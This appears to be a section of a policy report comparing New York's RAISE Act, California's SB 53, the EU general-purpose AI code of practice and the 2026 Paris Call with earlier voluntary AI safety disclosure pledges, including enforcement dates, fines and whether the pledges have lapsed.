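New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She objected that the bill put broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the act close to California's law.

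New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, repeats California's disclosure duties almost word for word, with the same thresholds, transparency report and grounds for redaction. But a framework in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. A framework that satisfies California's law might therefore be too vague for New York's.

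The larger difference is that New York created a rule-making office inside its Department of Financial Services. The office may consider further publication requirements, so it could add items from the White House checklist without a new law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the state keeps these reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals.

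New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until it takes effect, but the state has been preparing. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's (2026) *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Another state law, Illinois's SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

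### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and a company may instead show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements. The European Commission says the code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models pose "systemic risk". Article 51 of the act presumes such risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

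Independent experts wrote the code, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind the safety chapter.

In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office. The public may see much less, because under Measure 10.2 signatories publish summaries of these documents only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

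Outsiders can't easily judge whether a public summary is necessary. A signatory could argue that it isn't, because the AI Office already has the full report. A critic could reply that some publication is nearly always necessary, because independent researchers can't help assess a risk they haven't heard of. Both arguments are plausible, and the company decides first. The measure is weaker than either pledge on public disclosure, although it gives a regulator more than the pledges did.

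The transparency chapter also mostly concerns disclosure to private parties. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* describes documentation that helps other companies build the model into their products and comply with the act. A business customer may therefore learn about a model's limitations from a document that ordinary users never see.

The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or recall a model until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It has had these powers for only four months. Under Article 111, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

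| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with over 10^26 operations | Same | Systemic-risk rules presumed to apply above 10^25 operations |
| Companies covered | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | Same | Any provider of such a model in the EU |
| Public report due | Before or at deployment | Same | A summary if necessary, with no fixed date |
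| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force, with Commission enforcement since August |

For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

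### What became mandatory

The table compares the White House and Seoul items with these laws. The second column describes both California's current law and New York's law from January 2027, because their disclosure terms are nearly identical. "If necessary" refers to the condition in Measure 10.2.

| Promise | California and New York | EU code | Still only a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House: capabilities | Languages, types of output and results on catastrophic risks, at deployment | Documentation for regulators and business customers | A public account of what the model can do in general |
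| White House: limitations | Nothing | Documentation for business customers | A public account of the model's weaknesses |
| White House: appropriate uses | Intended uses, at deployment | Documentation for regulators and business customers | Little |
| White House: inappropriate uses | General restrictions, at deployment | Documentation for regulators and business customers | Warnings about uses that are unsuitable but permitted |
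| White House: safety evaluations | Summaries and results for catastrophic risks, at deployment | Summary of results on systemic risks, if necessary | Results of other safety tests |
| White House: societal risks | Nothing on fairness or bias | Only if they amount to systemic risks, and if necessary | Nearly everything |
| White House: results of adversarial testing | As far as the catastrophic-risk assessment includes them | As far as the summary includes them | Red-team findings on lesser harms |
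| White House: red-teaming and safety procedures | The framework, and steps taken for the model, at deployment | Summary of safeguards, if necessary | Procedures for lesser harms |
| Seoul: a safety framework | The framework, with redactions | Summary, if necessary | Frameworks from companies below the thresholds |
| Seoul: openness about implementation | Assessments, results and steps taken, at deployment | Summary, if necessary | Public information before deployment |
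| Seoul: the role of outsiders | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement, at deployment | No separate public statement | Whether outsiders judge the framework or check compliance |
| Seoul: changes and reasons | Material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Summary of updates, if necessary | Reasons for smaller changes |

The main gain is a deadline for model reports. Neither pledge set one, but large developers in California must now publish these reports by the day of deployment.

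The gaps exist because the laws, like the safety frameworks, focus on catastrophe. Biased hiring tools or wrong drug doses could harm many people without causing a single incident of the kind that California defines. The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider and includes harm to fundamental rights, so discrimination on a large enough scale might qualify. Otherwise, a company that publishes nothing about bias breaks no disclosure rule in these three laws, but if it signed the White House commitments and the model is in scope, it has broken a promise.

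### The laws applied to earlier releases

If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had exceeded its computing threshold, Google would have had to publish a summary of the model's dangerous-capability results on the day of release, not 34 days later. Google could have redacted sensitive details but would have had to say so.

Google's explanation that the release was experimental might still have led to a dispute under SB 53. Under that law, a developer doesn't "deploy" a model by giving others access for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, and Google said it released experimental versions to gather feedback. This exclusion would be a poor fit for a model that hundreds of millions of people could use for free, but it might well cover a small trial with chosen customers.

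The pledges compare a model with its competitors, while the state laws count the computing operations used to train it. Under those laws, OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model would have depended on that count. If OpenAI had used more than 10^26 operations, it would have owed a report even if rivals had more advanced models. The threshold avoids disputes over benchmarks, but outsiders often can't check whether a model exceeds it, because companies disclose little about their computing power. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

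Disclosure by companies below the laws' thresholds depends more on the pledges. A developer with a very large model but revenue of $400 million must publish only a basic report under California law, with no risk assessment, and the law sets no fine for failing to publish it. Image generators such as Adobe's probably don't count as general-purpose models under the state laws, but the White House commitments can cover image models.

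### Federal attempts to override state law

The state laws may not survive unchanged. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that New York and California were setting the rules in practice while Congress struggled to agree on federal ones.

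An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Federal agencies would have to win in court, or Congress would have to pass a law overriding the states. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The order did not stop New York from registering developers and setting up an enforcement unit in November 2026.

The Trump administration shows little sign of relying on the White House commitments. It left them in place when it rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but that took no effort because nobody in government had been monitoring them. The president also can't decide alone whether they are still in effect, because their text makes their end depend on regulation, not on a change of administration.

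### Whether the White House commitments have lapsed

The companies promised to keep the commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. A company could now reasonably argue that the commitments no longer apply. SB 53 is in force and deals with public reporting, risk testing, the security of model weights and information sharing with government, the subjects of four of the eight commitments. The AI Act adds rules on marking AI-generated content, the subject of a fifth. The clause doesn't require regulations to cover all the same issues, and nothing in it limits them to federal ones. The White House also called the commitments a bridge to government action, and two large states and the EU have since acted.

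There is a stronger case that California's SB 53 has not released companies from their 2023 White House commitments. The law does not require them to research societal risks such as bias or to use AI on society's greatest challenges, each of which is a whole commitment. Even on public reporting, it leaves out limitations, fairness and most red-teaming results. The companies made their promises to the federal government, and in 2023 Morrison Foerster's lawyers took "regulations" in the commitments to mean federal ones. The federal government is trying to override SB 53, so it would be odd if the law had released companies from those promises.

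If each commitment can lapse separately, the dispute matters less than it seems. A company must still publish on the issues the law covers, and its promises on other issues, such as bias, continue because the condition for their expiry hasn't been met. A company gains much from the argument only if all eight commitments end together, since a law about catastrophes would then release it from a promise about discrimination. Nothing in the text supports that reading, and it would defeat the purpose of a promise meant to last until something replaced it.

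Trade secrets are an exception, because California law lets companies redact them and the White House pledge doesn't. A developer that redacts a test result to protect a trade secret complies with the law, but it breaks the pledge if the pledge still applies.

The Seoul commitments contain no expiry clause, so the new laws don't end them. Companies that signed are still responsible to the public for whatever they promised beyond the legal minimum.

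### Whether lawmakers built on the pledges

California's legislature gave its reasons in the opening findings of SB 53. In one, it states that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail, which makes mandatory reporting necessary. New York's amending bill repeats this finding with only small changes.

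This is direct evidence that lawmakers took the frameworks as their starting point. It is weaker evidence that the pledges influenced the laws, because neither law mentions the White House or Seoul commitments and the findings attribute the practice to the developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so a legislature could have written the same sentence without the summit. But most of the other frameworks came out around the Seoul deadline, and it is easier to call something an industry practice when a dozen companies follow it than when three do.

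SB 53 names a different source for its principles, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the group's final report strongly emphasised transparency, and Senator Scott Wiener then amended the bill to include the report's findings. The California Legislature's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists three advocacy organisations as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project.

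Some provisions of SB 53 closely resemble the Seoul text, notably the duties to justify each material change and to report how far outside evaluators took part. Developers' frameworks contained similar provisions by 2025, so the drafters could have found them in either place. Most likely, the pledges influenced the laws mainly by increasing the number of frameworks that legislators could cite.

### What the Paris Call adds

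On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Its text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) cites the Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process as groundwork, but not the White House commitments.

Developers of frontier models "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". The American laws largely leave out general capabilities and limitations. "Known risks" isn't limited to catastrophes, so a developer that had found serious bias in its model would have trouble leaving it out. The words "where appropriate" qualify the developers' promise to support independent evaluation but not their promise to disclose.

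The Call doesn't specify to whom companies must disclose, by when or in how much detail, and it doesn't define a frontier model. A company could tell its government about a weakness and claim to have kept its word. A separate passage is clearer about the audience, because in it the signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository. Neither earlier pledge asked for a common format, which would make companies' results much easier to compare. The text doesn't define "sensitive", so companies could still leave out the results that readers most want.

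The list of signatories has changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies and says it remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's copy, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI.

Of the ten companies, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed both earlier pledges, and Mistral had signed only the Seoul commitments. The Call adds least for the first four, which had already promised the White House more detailed reports. It adds more for Mistral, which had accepted only a one-line version of the reporting pledge. The other five, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia, had signed neither.

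Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked enforcement power. Like the earlier pledges, it carries no penalty for violations. Because it is a declaration rather than a regulation, it can't end the White House commitments.
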